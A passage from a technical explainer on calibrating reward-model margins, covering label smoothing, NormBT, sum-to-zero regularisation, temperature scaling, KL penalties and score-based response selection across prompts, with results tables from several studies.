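The slope is σ(Δ) − (1 − m), which reaches zero at Δ = log((1 − m)/m). This gives a margin of 2.2 for m = 0.1, 2.9 for m = 0.05 and 4.6 for m = 0.01. A pair with one label now has a finite best margin, but the developer's choice of m determines it. If m is the same for every pair, the target margin is the same for near-ties and obvious wins.

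### Pairs that lie far apart

Two pairs with the same label and the same training time can still end up with different margins. For the last layer, the gradient from one pair is −(1 − σ(Δ))x, so its length is

(1 − σ(Δ)) × (distance between the two hidden states)

The first factor measures the prediction error, while the second does not depend on whether the model is right. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) named this effect representation distance bias and showed that, if the network is smooth enough, the gradient for all the other layers has an upper bound of the same form.

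Xie and colleagues compare a safety pair, in which one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, with a coding pair, in which the two programs are nearly identical but one contains a logical error. The safety responses differ greatly in their text and hidden states, so if the model is equally wrong about both pairs, the safety pair produces a much larger update. The researchers also grouped pairs with nearly equal prediction errors and found that the gradient still grew with the distance between responses within each group. On RewardBench, a standard ranking test for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance between responses and the smallest average gradients.

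The effect on the margin is larger than the effect on the gradient. A step along x changes w · x in proportion to the squared distance. If only the last layer learns and one pair trains alone from a margin of 0, the earlier result becomes

Δ + e^Δ = 1 + η × distance² × t

At ηt = 10, a pair at distance 1 reaches a margin of 2.2, while a pair at distance 3 reaches 4.5.

NormBT, the correction that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by

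(running average of the distance) / (distance for this pair)

Close pairs get more weight than distant pairs. The running average keeps the typical weight near 1 as the hidden states spread out during training. The optimiser treats the weight as a constant, so training cannot lower the loss by changing the distance used to compute the weight.

The weight cancels one of the two factors of distance. In the example, with a running average of 2, the margins become 2.9 and 4.0, and the gap between them falls from 2.3 to 1.1.

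Xie and colleagues trained two language models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each and measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model and training data | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 72.3% | 73.6% | 75.4% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 76.9% |
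| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 78.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.1% | 74.6% |

Most of the gain came from reasoning pairs, as the argument about distance predicts. Accuracy fell on some other pairs, including chat pairs in the last setting, where it dropped from 86.0% to 83.8%. Without the running average, NormBT did worse than the standard loss, averaging 67.8% for gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback. Label smoothing also lowered accuracy on Unified-Feedback, from 72.3% to 70.0% for gemma-2b-it and from 75.2% to 74.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Xie and colleagues attribute these drops to weaker updates for all pairs, including close pairs whose updates were already small.

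NormBT changes which pairs get large margins more than it changes the overall scale. When Lin and colleagues trained with it, the average margin was 1.45, compared with 1.49 for the standard loss.

### A penalty on the average score

Hong and colleagues blame the spreading hidden states for reward models that do well on familiar data and badly on new data. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the standard loss:

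λ × (average of all the scores in the batch)²

A batch is the group of pairs that the network processes in one step, and the average covers both chosen and rejected responses.

This penalty restrains the margins less directly than it may seem to. Its derivative is the same for every score in the batch, so it moves all the scores up or down together, and a common shift cancels in each margin. Write a for the average of a pair's two scores. Over random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty is

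λ × [(mean of a)² + (variance of a)/B]

The penalty keeps the overall level of the scores near zero and, more weakly, keeps that level similar across prompts. Because the penalty doesn't include the margins, it can reduce them only indirectly, through the network weights that produce both the levels and the margins.

Hong and colleagues give a different gradient, proportional to each response's own score, and use it to argue that the penalty restrains extreme scores. That gradient comes from a penalty on the average of the squared scores, which would shrink margins, rather than from the loss they define.

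In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the penalty lowered the average margin slightly, from 1.49 to 1.43 (about 4%).

The penalty may still help with ranking. Hong and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of "true" preferences. They tested on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. Ordinary reward models did worse on responses from new language models. In one comparison, rank agreement with ArmoRM (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.71 on new prompts to 0.59 when the responses also came from new models. Reward models trained with the penalty agreed best with ArmoRM in all four combinations, and the lengths of their hidden states varied less.

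The same researchers also tried losses that act on the margin directly. A hinge loss, which becomes zero once the margin exceeds a set value, sometimes outperformed the standard loss on responses from new models. Adding a term to the standard loss that separately raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one consistently reduced accuracy. Both results fit the idea that margins that keep growing do harm. But a third loss, which divides the margin by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), underperformed in all four combinations of prompts and responses. Doubling all the scores leaves this loss unchanged, so training with it does not favor one scale over another.

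On RM-Bench, a test in which some pairs differ only subtly, Hong and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty for a model with 8 billion parameters:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on easy pairs and raised it on hard ones, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Others have found little benefit. Xie and colleagues measured an average of 72.2% on RewardBench with the penalty and 72.3% without it. *BaseReward* (2025), which presents a reward model for images and text, reports tests of a similar zero-centring penalty and omits it from the default training.

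### Equal accuracy, different margins

The experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how far margins can vary while accuracy stays the same. They trained the 60 models by combining five losses with four kinds of label and running each combination with three random seeds. All the models started from the same small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, and used the same training pairs. Three of the losses were the standard loss, NormBT and the sum-to-zero penalty. The other two were APLOT, which subtracts a varying amount from each margin during training, and DARM, which also trains the network to tell the real prompt from versions with parts hidden.

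One kind of label was the usual hard label, which gives the chosen response a target probability of 1. The other three were soft targets, with an average of about 0.96:

- "Intact" targets ranged from 0.905 to 0.995. The researchers mixed the hard label, at 90% weight, with a probability from a separate statistical model that predicted how clear each preference was.
- "Reassigned" targets were the same numbers, shuffled among pairs from the same data source.
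- "Uniform" targets gave every pair from a source that source's average.

The team then measured margins on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. For each loss, the table gives the average margin with hard labels and the share that remained under each kind of soft target.

| Loss | Average margin, hard labels | Uniform | Intact | Reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 1.49 | 83% | 90% | 82% |
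| NormBT | 1.45 | 87% | 92% | 86% |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 1.43 | 84% | 93% | 83% |
| APLOT | 1.27 | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| DARM | 1.28 | 78% | 91% | 83% |

The retained share ranges from 78% to 93%. Accuracy stayed within 0.23 percentage points of the matching hard-label models on average, and all the confidence intervals lay within one point, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have noticed no difference.

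Soft targets reduced the margins even though a target of 0.96 corresponds to a margin of about 3.2, twice the average that the models reached with hard labels. Smoothing also changes the balance between conflicting labels. If 88% of judges prefer A, the best margin is 2.0 without smoothing and about 1.7 with m = 0.04. If 98% prefer A, it falls from about 4 to 2.8. Smoothing therefore compresses large margins more than small ones, so multiplying all margins by the same factor cannot reproduce its effect.

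The difference between intact and reassigned targets is harder to explain, because both use the same set of values. The likely reason is that the intact targets were high for pairs the network found easy. Hard-label models trained with the standard loss ranked 90% of pairs correctly in the half with higher predicted clarity, and 57% in the other half. Reassignment gives some easy pairs lower targets, which limits margins that would otherwise be large. Consistent with this, the advantage of intact over reassigned targets was nearly four times as large in the easier half.

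The larger margins under intact targets are not necessarily better. The separate model that predicted clarity used features from the same DeBERTa network, so its targets may reflect which comparisons are easy for that network more than how strongly people feel. After Lin and colleagues fitted a temperature to each model, the difference in predictive loss between intact and reassigned targets was too small to distinguish from chance.

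### Comparing two models or two checkpoints

Even the random seed affects the scale. With the standard loss and hard labels, the three runs had average margins of 1.45, 1.57 and 1.46, and accuracies between 74.3% and 74.9%. Lin and colleagues trained a second set of three models with the same main settings and seed numbers, and their average margins differed from those of the first set by 1% to 2%.

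In reinforcement learning with unnormalised scores, replacing the model at 1.45 with the one at 1.57 would act like lowering the KL penalty β by about 8%.

Published reward models differ far more than this. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, ran two of them on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They converted each margin into the probability the model gives to the annotator's chosen response.

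| Probability given to the chosen response | Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 13.8% of pairs | 0.3% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 42.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 18.4% | 14.8% |
| 0.99 and above | 21.0% | 2.0% |

A margin above 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 99%, is routine for the Nvidia model and rare for the OpenAssistant one. The counts also allow a rough check on calibration. The Nvidia model gave one response a probability of at least 90% in 4,916 pairs, and the annotator had chosen the other response in 31% of them. A calibrated model would be wrong in at most about 10%. The OpenAssistant model gave a probability that high in 1,515 pairs and was wrong in 6% of them. On these data, the Nvidia model's large margins greatly overstate how often annotators agree with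 it. That doesn't make it the worse model in general, since its training data may reflect different standards from those of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

Large margins also make small differences between training runs matter more. Xu and Kankanhalli consider two models that both learn a probability of 0.02 for C over B. For A over C, the first model learns 0.9801 and the second 0.9999, which correspond to margins of 3.9 and 9.2. Adding the margin of −3.9 for C over B gives a margin for A over B of 0.0 in the first model and 5.3 in the second. The first model therefore predicts an even split between A and B, while the second predicts that over 99% of judges prefer A.

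A higher average margin at a later checkpoint of the same run is therefore weak evidence of progress. In the one-pair example, the margin rises from 4.6 to 6.9 with no new information. Accuracy on held-out pairs shows whether the ranking has improved, and held-out loss also shows whether the margins have become too large for the labels.

One way to compare margins across two models is to divide each margin by its model's average margin on a shared set of pairs. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of correction by rescaling hard-label models to match the average margin of soft-target models, then comparing how much the scores changed when they edited a response, for example by lengthening it or adding a heading. For all three kinds of soft target under the standard loss, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance, though with only three seeds the uncertainty was wide.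 With APLOT and uniform targets, the soft-target models' scores still changed less, by 2% to 3% of the average margin, so rescaling had not made the two sets of scores equivalent.

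## What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling divides every margin Δ by one number, T, chosen so that the probabilities σ(Δ/T) fit held-out labels as well as possible. Dividing each model's margins by their average makes two reward models comparable, but it doesn't show whether either model's margins match people's choices.

### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained reward model, so that its scores no longer change.
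2. Take comparisons that the model did not train on, preferably with new prompts, and compute the margin Δ of the chosen response over the rejected one.
3. Find the positive T that minimises the average of −log σ(Δ/T).
4. Report σ(Δ/T) as the preference probability, and check it on further comparisons that played no part in fitting T.

A T above 1 shrinks the margins, and a T below 1 stretches them. Suppose a model gives 1,000 held-out pairs a margin of 1 and another 1,000 a margin of 3. It predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scoring response 73% and 95% of the time, but they do so only 62% and 82% of the time. The fitted T of 2 reduces the margins to 0.5 and 1.5, which predict 62% and 82%, and lowers the average loss from 0.64 to 0.57. A single T corrects both groups because both margins were too large by the same factor.

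As a function of 1/T, the average loss is convex, so it has no false minima and a computer finds the best value almost instantly. At that value,

average of |Δ| × (1 if annotators chose the higher-scoring response, otherwise 0) = average of |Δ| × σ(|Δ|/T)

At the fitted temperature T, observed and predicted accuracy agree when each pair is weighted by the size of its margin, so pairs with large margins have the most influence on T. A finite, positive solution does not always exist. The loss keeps falling as T approaches zero if the model ranks every held-out pair correctly, and it keeps falling as T grows if the average margin of chosen over rejected responses is zero or negative.

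*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) suggests another measure of fit, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

Platt scaling is closely related to temperature scaling but also fits an intercept b, so it predicts σ(aΔ + b). Swapping A and B turns Δ into −Δ, and the two predictions must still add up to 1, so b should be zero for preference pairs. With b = 0.5, the formula would predict a 62% preference for the first of two identical responses. If the data always list the chosen response first, fitting b also fails, because raising it without limit drives the loss to zero.

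Randomising the order avoids this, as does entering each pair twice, once in each order with opposite labels. Lin and colleagues entered each pair twice and used no intercept when they trained the separate model that predicted how clear each preference was. An intercept makes sense when the order carries information, for instance if annotators favour the response on the left and the data record which response was on the left.

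### Measured temperatures

EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* reports a fitted temperature for a small open reward model with 184 million parameters. The developer trained it with the standard loss for one epoch on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. On the held-out split of 1,987 pairs, the best T was 1.167, so the raw margins were about 17% too large. In the published example, two answers to "What causes seasons?" have a raw margin of 1.22, which implies a 77% preference for the better answer. Dividing the margin by T lowers this to 74%.

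The fitted temperature depended slightly on the input length limit. Training cut each input off at 512 tokens, but EvalForge's software later scored live responses at up to 1,024 tokens with the T fitted at 512. Refitting at 1,024 gave 1.14. The difference is small, but the developer had not known it would be, and now stores the length limit next to T in the model's configuration file.

Lin and colleagues fitted a separate T for each of their 60 reward models on 11,026 pairs, then measured the loss on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. The table gives the average loss after temperature scaling.

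| Training loss | Hard labels | Uniform | Intact | Reassigned | Accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.513 | 0.515 | 73.6% |
| NormBT | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 73.5% |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 0.517 | 0.515 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 73.6% |
| APLOT | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.530 | 72.6% |
| DARM | 0.531 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.534 | 72.4% |

Soft targets reduced the average margin by up to 22%. Giving each model its own temperature removed this difference in scale. The losses within a row then differed by at most 0.006, so the models predicted choices about equally well.

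The figures also show that margins carry information beyond the ranking. A forecaster who knew only that the higher-scoring response wins 73.6% of the time would give that probability to every pair and have a loss of 0.577. The standard models reach 0.514 because they rank pairs correctly more often when the margin is larger.

Other models need different corrections. The helpfulness-only model that Bai and colleagues tested followed σ(Δ) closely, so its best T would have been close to 1. Their mixed model was slightly underconfident and would have needed a T a little below 1. The Nvidia reward model that Xu and Kankanhalli tested was very overconfident. When it predicted a preference with at least 90% probability, annotators agreed only 69% of the time. A 90% prediction corresponds to a margin of 2.2 and a 69% prediction to a margin of 0.8, so T would have to exceed 2.7 to bring the average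 prediction for these pairs down to 69%.

Language models that classify content can be worse calibrated than those that score responses. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. It measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Over 20 random splits of the data, a single temperature reduced this error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

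Calibration error can be low with other training methods too. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models by ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories. It then fitted a slope and an intercept to the margins on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs, and the calibration error on the other half was 2.76%.

### What stays the same

Because T is positive, temperature scaling leaves every ranking unchanged, so the accuracy on pairs and the winner of best-of-n stay the same. It also keeps the margins in the same order. *Safety-Flag* tested a policy of sending the least confident decisions to a human reviewer, and a single T did not change which decisions were least confident.

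An exception is when a developer adds up the scores of several reward models. Dividing each model's scores by its own T changes the models' relative weights, which can change the ranking by total score.

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the probability itself. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied process reward models, which score the steps of a partial solution to a problem. Users often read such a score as p, the probability that a language model continuing from that point will reach the right answer. If p is correct, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

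n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives seven attempts when p = 0.5, but only two when p = 0.9. Park and colleagues used the formula to set the number of attempts per problem, up to 64. The original scores overestimated p so much that the formula allowed about one attempt per problem, and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 23% of a set of math problems. With calibrated scores, it solved 46% using 64% of the maximum number of attempts, compared with 48% when it made all 64 attempts on every problem. The calibration method was more elaborate than a single temperature. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-n with a fixed number of attempts would not have needed calibration.

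Rescaling is also useful as an experimental control, as in Lin and colleagues' test of how reward models react to edited responses. A model with smaller margins will usually react less to everything, edits included. For each soft-target model, the researchers therefore multiplied the scores of the matching hard-label model by

c = (average |Δ| of the soft-target model) / (average |Δ| of the hard-label model)

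computed on calibration prompts. Like 1/T, c is a single positive factor that leaves accuracy unchanged. But it matches one model to another and uses no labels, so it doesn't make either model calibrated.

With the standard loss and uniform targets, edits to length, tone and agreement at first seemed to have less effect, by 6.7% of the average margin. The estimate was −1.4% when the comparison used the rescaled model, with an interval that included zero, so the smaller scale accounted for the apparent robustness. APLOT with uniform targets kept some advantage after rescaling, with c ranging from 0.82 to 0.88 across the three seeds. The average margins still matched to within 0.5% on new prompts, so a poor match does not explain the remaining advantage.

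### Temperature and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, T does make a difference, and a short derivation shows how much. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of response y and π(y) the trained policy's. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

Define a third policy,

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel, and what remains is

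β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. A prompt offset multiplies Z and every exp(r(y)/β) by the same factor, so it doesn't change π*.

Dividing r by T changes the exponent to r/(Tβ), which is exactly what multiplying β by T would do. For two responses, the best policy satisfies

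π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^(Δ/β)

If the margins are calibrated, e^Δ equals the odds that a judge prefers A. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the starting odds by the judges' odds. With β = 0.5 it multiplies them by the square of the judges' odds, and with β = 0.1 by the tenth power. So calibration gives β the same meaning for every reward model.

If a developer replaces a calibrated reward model with one whose fitted T is 2, dividing the new scores by 2 or doubling β keeps the penalty equally strong relative to the reward. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one whose policy people like best makes this correction without computing T.

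Many training runs don't follow the formula closely. Normalising scores to a standard deviation of 1 cancels any earlier division by T, and β then relates to the spread of the scores instead of to log-odds. Training may also stop long before it reaches the best policy. Bai and colleagues used unnormalised scores with a penalty weight of only 0.001. The divergence was typically below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1, and they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They also saw no good reason to use log-odds as the reward, other than that earlier work had done so. They suggested that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might do more to improve a policy's worst responses.

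### Two groups with the same margin

A single T corrects the average error, so opposite errors can cancel and go unnoticed. For example, a reward model might give a margin of 2 to every pair in two equally large groups of prompts, such as factual questions and requests for poems. That margin predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time. They do in the first group, but in the second they prefer it only 62% of the time.

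Overall agreement is 75%, so the best temperature solves σ(2/T) = 0.75. This gives T = 2/log 3, or about 1.8. The corrected model predicts 75% for every pair, which matches the overall agreement rate but is off by 13 percentage points in each group.

| Group | Observed agreement | Loss with T = 1 | Loss with T = 1.8 | Loss with a separate T per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 0.367 | 0.420 | 0.367 (T = 1.0) |
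| Second | 62% | 0.887 | 0.705 | 0.664 (T = 4.1) |
| Both | 75% | 0.627 | 0.562 | 0.515 |

The shared temperature lowers the average loss but worsens the first group's predictions, which had been correct. The usual calibration check doesn't reveal this. All the pairs fall into one bin, where the prediction and the observed frequency are both 75%, so the calibration error is zero. But in reinforcement learning with β = 1, the best policy would multiply the odds of the better response by 3 in both groups, while the judges' odds are 7.3 in one and 1.6 in the other.

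*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with weather forecasts. Two forecasts both put the chance of rain at 30% but differ on sun and snow. It rains on 20% of the days with the first forecast and 40% of the days with the second, so pooling the days makes the rain forecasts look well calibrated. A stricter check, which compares only days with identical forecasts for all three kinds of weather, reveals the error. That check would not help with the two groups of prompts, because a choice between two responses has only one free probability and the groups' forecasts are already identical. Only splitting the data by type of prompt reveals the difference.

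There is some evidence that reward models behave differently from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts with a helpfulness reward model and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank for that prompt varied between prompts. This shows that the spread of scores varies, but it doesn't by itself show that people's agreement with the margins varies too. Agreement could vary because annotators' choices are noisier or the model is less accurate on some prompts than on others.

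### More flexible corrections

Isotonic regression replaces the single factor with a step function that never decreases, fitted to map margins to observed frequencies. It can correct a model whose small margins are accurate but whose large ones are inflated, which no single T can do. It can give different margins the same probability, but it cannot reverse the order of two predictions. Histogram binning, which *How Humans Help LLMs* used, can reverse their order because it allows the curve to decrease.

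Neither method would help with the two groups above, because every pair there has the same margin and any function of the margin gives them all the same prediction. Park and colleagues found this limitation in practice when they tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning on process reward models. The methods worked only when the scores were consistently too high or consistently too low, and they typically failed on competition problems unlike the data used for fitting. The researchers' own method retrained the model's last layer, so the correction could depend on the question and on the position of the step. With one widely used process reward model and solutions from six language models, it reduced the calibration error on the competition problems from 24–51% to 0.4–10%.

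Another disadvantage of flexible curves for reward models is that the corrected margins may no longer be differences between scores. Suppose isotonic regression turns a margin of 1 into 0.8 and a margin of 2 into 1.2. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the corrected margins are 0.8 and 0.8, but the corrected margin of A over C is 1.2 instead of their sum, 1.6. No three scores have these differences, so the corrected probabilities can be used as forecasts but not as a reward for single responses. Multiplying by a constant is the only increasing correction that always keeps margins additive.

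Fitting a separate temperature for each domain, such as coding, chat or safety, avoids the problem, because all responses to a prompt share that prompt's domain. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to using a separate β for each domain. It also repairs the two-group example if the developer's domains separate the two groups. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a related idea during training instead of afterwards. Its Bradley–Terry model learns a temperature for each group of annotations that reflect the same values, and averages the temperatures when an annotation belongs to several groups.

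All these corrections need more labels than a single T does. If a model is already calibrated and every margin is 1.5, the standard error of the fitted 1/T is about 24% with 50 comparisons, 12% with 200 and 4% with 2,000. Fitting a separate T for each of ten domains takes ten times as many comparisons for the same precision. Histogram binning requires estimating a frequency in every bin, and if that frequency is near 75%, a standard error of two percentage points takes about 470 comparisons. Ten bins then need about 4,700, and ten bins in each of ten domains need about 47,000, as many as some entire training sets contain.

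### When the responses change

A fitted temperature depends on both the reward model and the responses used to fit it. Reinforcement learning changes the responses, and it favours those that the reward model scores too highly. Annotators may then agree with the reward model less often at the same margin. If they agreed with it on 75% of pairs with a margin of 2 when the developer fitted T, but on only 60% after training, the best T for such pairs has risen from 1.8 to 4.9.

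Bai and colleagues divided their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised policies against only one of the two. Early in policy training, both models gave a policy's responses similar scores. Later, the other model gave lower scores than the one used for optimisation. Some of the reward gained late in training therefore came from errors specific to one reward model, and rescaling that model beforehand could not have corrected them.

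They also found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both responses scored highly. One of their explanations was that good responses have similar scores. This alone would not harm calibration, since smaller margins already predict lower accuracy. But calibration could suffer for the other two reasons they gave, which were that good responses may be harder to tell apart and that the training data contained few of them.

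LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, compared how new prompts and new responses affect OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model. The prompts were texts to be summarised, and the responses were pairs of English summaries. They translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
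|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New responses did much more damage than new prompts. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original text. The best T can therefore rise and then fall as responses become less familiar. Translation and random word changes are crude substitutes for what reinforcement learning does to responses, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly a fitted T becomes outdated during training.

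Similar problems occur outside reward models. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which presents models that choose among given options, reports that temperatures fitted on one calibration set did not always suit another benchmark. As a precaution, the developers replaced any fitted temperature below 1 with 1, so calibration could make the models less confident but not more.

The usual remedy is to refit the temperature on new data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends collecting 50 to 200 new labels and says that refitting should recover 80–90% of the lost calibration. This is a rule of thumb for fast decision models in general, and the standard errors above suggest that 50 labels give only a rough value. Refitting also assumes that the model still ranks responses well. EvalForge's model ranked 70% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but scored 25.3% on RewardBench 2, where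 guessing gives about 25% on most parts. On data like these, the best temperature would be very large, and every prediction would be close to 50%. With the original T of 1.167, the model would keep making confident predictions that are right no more often than chance.

### What the labels measure

Each label used to fit T records one choice, so the fit adjusts the margins to how often the annotators in the calibration set choose the higher-scoring response. EvalForge's temperature calibrates its reward model to the choices of the language model that labelled UltraFeedback. In a test against 15 votes by one person, the reward model matched 6, but 15 votes are too few to distinguish its accuracy from chance.

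Utility can be inferred from choices only relative to noise, so the fitted T would double for a second group of annotators with the same values but twice the noise scale.

The labels also don't record how much an annotator cared about the difference. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a summary without a spelling mistake to the same summary with one, and 95% prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. A calibrated model gives both pairs a margin of log 19, or about 2.9. Most people would say the second difference matters far more, but any temperature that increased its margin would fit the annotators' choices less well.

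## Comparing scores and margins across prompts

Developers compare a reward model's outputs across prompts whenever they filter a dataset. They compare scores when they keep every response that scores above 2, and margins when they keep every pair with a margin above 1.

Scores from different prompts are hard to compare because each prompt's offset is arbitrary. Different offsets could change which of two responses to different prompts scores higher, without changing the loss. The offset cancels in the margin between two responses to the same prompt, so margins don't have this problem. But margins measure utility differences relative to noise, so a larger margin on one prompt than on another indicates a larger utility gap only if annotators' choices are about equally noisy on both.

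### A separate noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, take the model of a noisy judge behind the Bradley–Terry formula and give each prompt x its own noise scale, q(x). An unclear request, for example, might have a large q(x). If r_A and r_B are the utilities of the two responses, the choice probability becomes

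P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B)/q(x))

Now multiply the utilities and the noise scale of one prompt by the same positive number k. The probability stays the same, because

(k·r_A − k·r_B)/(k·q(x)) = (r_A − r_B)/q(x)

Since k can differ from prompt to prompt, a dataset with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 noise scales undetermined as well as 50,000 offsets.

Within one prompt, a margin of 2 still means twice the utility gap of a margin of 1, because both have the same q(x). Across prompts, a larger margin still means that judges agree more often, provided that the reward model is calibrated on both kinds of prompt, but it does not imply a larger utility gap.

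Reward margins are log-odds, so comparing them across prompts raises the same problem sociologists face when they compare logistic regression coefficients across groups. Paul Allison warned in 1999 that a coefficient can differ between two groups merely because unmeasured influences vary more in one of them. In his example, publishing articles seemed to raise the log-odds of promotion about twice as much for male biochemists as for female ones, but greater unexplained variation in the women's careers could account for the difference. Carina Mood extended the warning in 2010 to comparisons between samples, years, and models with different variables. She also pointed out that leaving out a variable shrinks the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other variables.

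Binary choices are not enough to estimate q(x), so Khorasani and colleagues also use strength ratings. Most of their prompts have only one pair of responses, so they fit a small network that predicts the scale from prompt features, with its output restricted to between 1/2 and 2. They don't claim to have recovered the annotators' noise. The fitted scale may also reflect task difficulty or errors in the models used to fit it.

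Other researchers remove the scale instead of estimating it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents, fits Bradley–Terry scores separately for each group of attempts at the same task with the same outcome. It treats these scores as having no common scale across tasks, so it subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This also removes real differences in spread. A group of two attempts with scores of 0.1 and −0.1 gets the same standardised values, 0.71 and −0.71, as a group with scores of 2 and −2. A later step sets values near zero to zero, but it uses the standardised values, so it treats both groups the same.

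### Selecting responses by score

Despite the free offsets, raw scores are of some use in practice for comparing responses to different prompts. For the Llama 2 models, published in 2023, Meta's researchers had three annotators rate responses on a seven-point quality scale and found that the average reward score rose with the rating. They concluded that a single response's score was a usable measure of quality, even though the reward models were trained on comparisons.

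The Llama 2 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if every prompt had a random offset, the offsets would average out over many prompts, and the average score would still rise with the rating as long as the model ranked responses correctly within each prompt. A better test is to pool responses to many prompts, select some by score, and check how good the selected ones are.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran that test in *Poolwise*. Their main dataset was a part of HelpSteer with 378 prompts and four responses to each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored all 1,512 responses with a reward model, kept the 454 highest-scoring responses (30%), and averaged the helpfulness ratings of those responses. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73.

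They then repeated the selection after removing each prompt's general score level. To estimate that level, they had two small language models write twelve more responses to each prompt and averaged the reward model's scores for them. They subtracted this average from the scores of the four original responses, which leaves every ranking and margin within a prompt unchanged.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, raw scores | Change after subtracting prompt means | Share of selection replaced |
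|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

Selecting responses by raw score beat chance for all six models, and subtracting the prompt means made the selection worse for all six. For the first model, subtracting the means changed half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. Because only half of the selection changed, its average rating fell by half of that difference, or 0.33. Most of the difference came from the prompts, because subtracting the means shifted the selection away from prompts with well-rated responses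 and towards prompts where all the responses were poor.

The three models trained on comparisons matter most here, because their loss does not penalise wrong offsets, whereas a loss based on ratings does. Even so, their prompt levels were useful too. WildReward, which its developers trained to give comparable scores across prompts, did no better than the six, with an average rating of 3.24.

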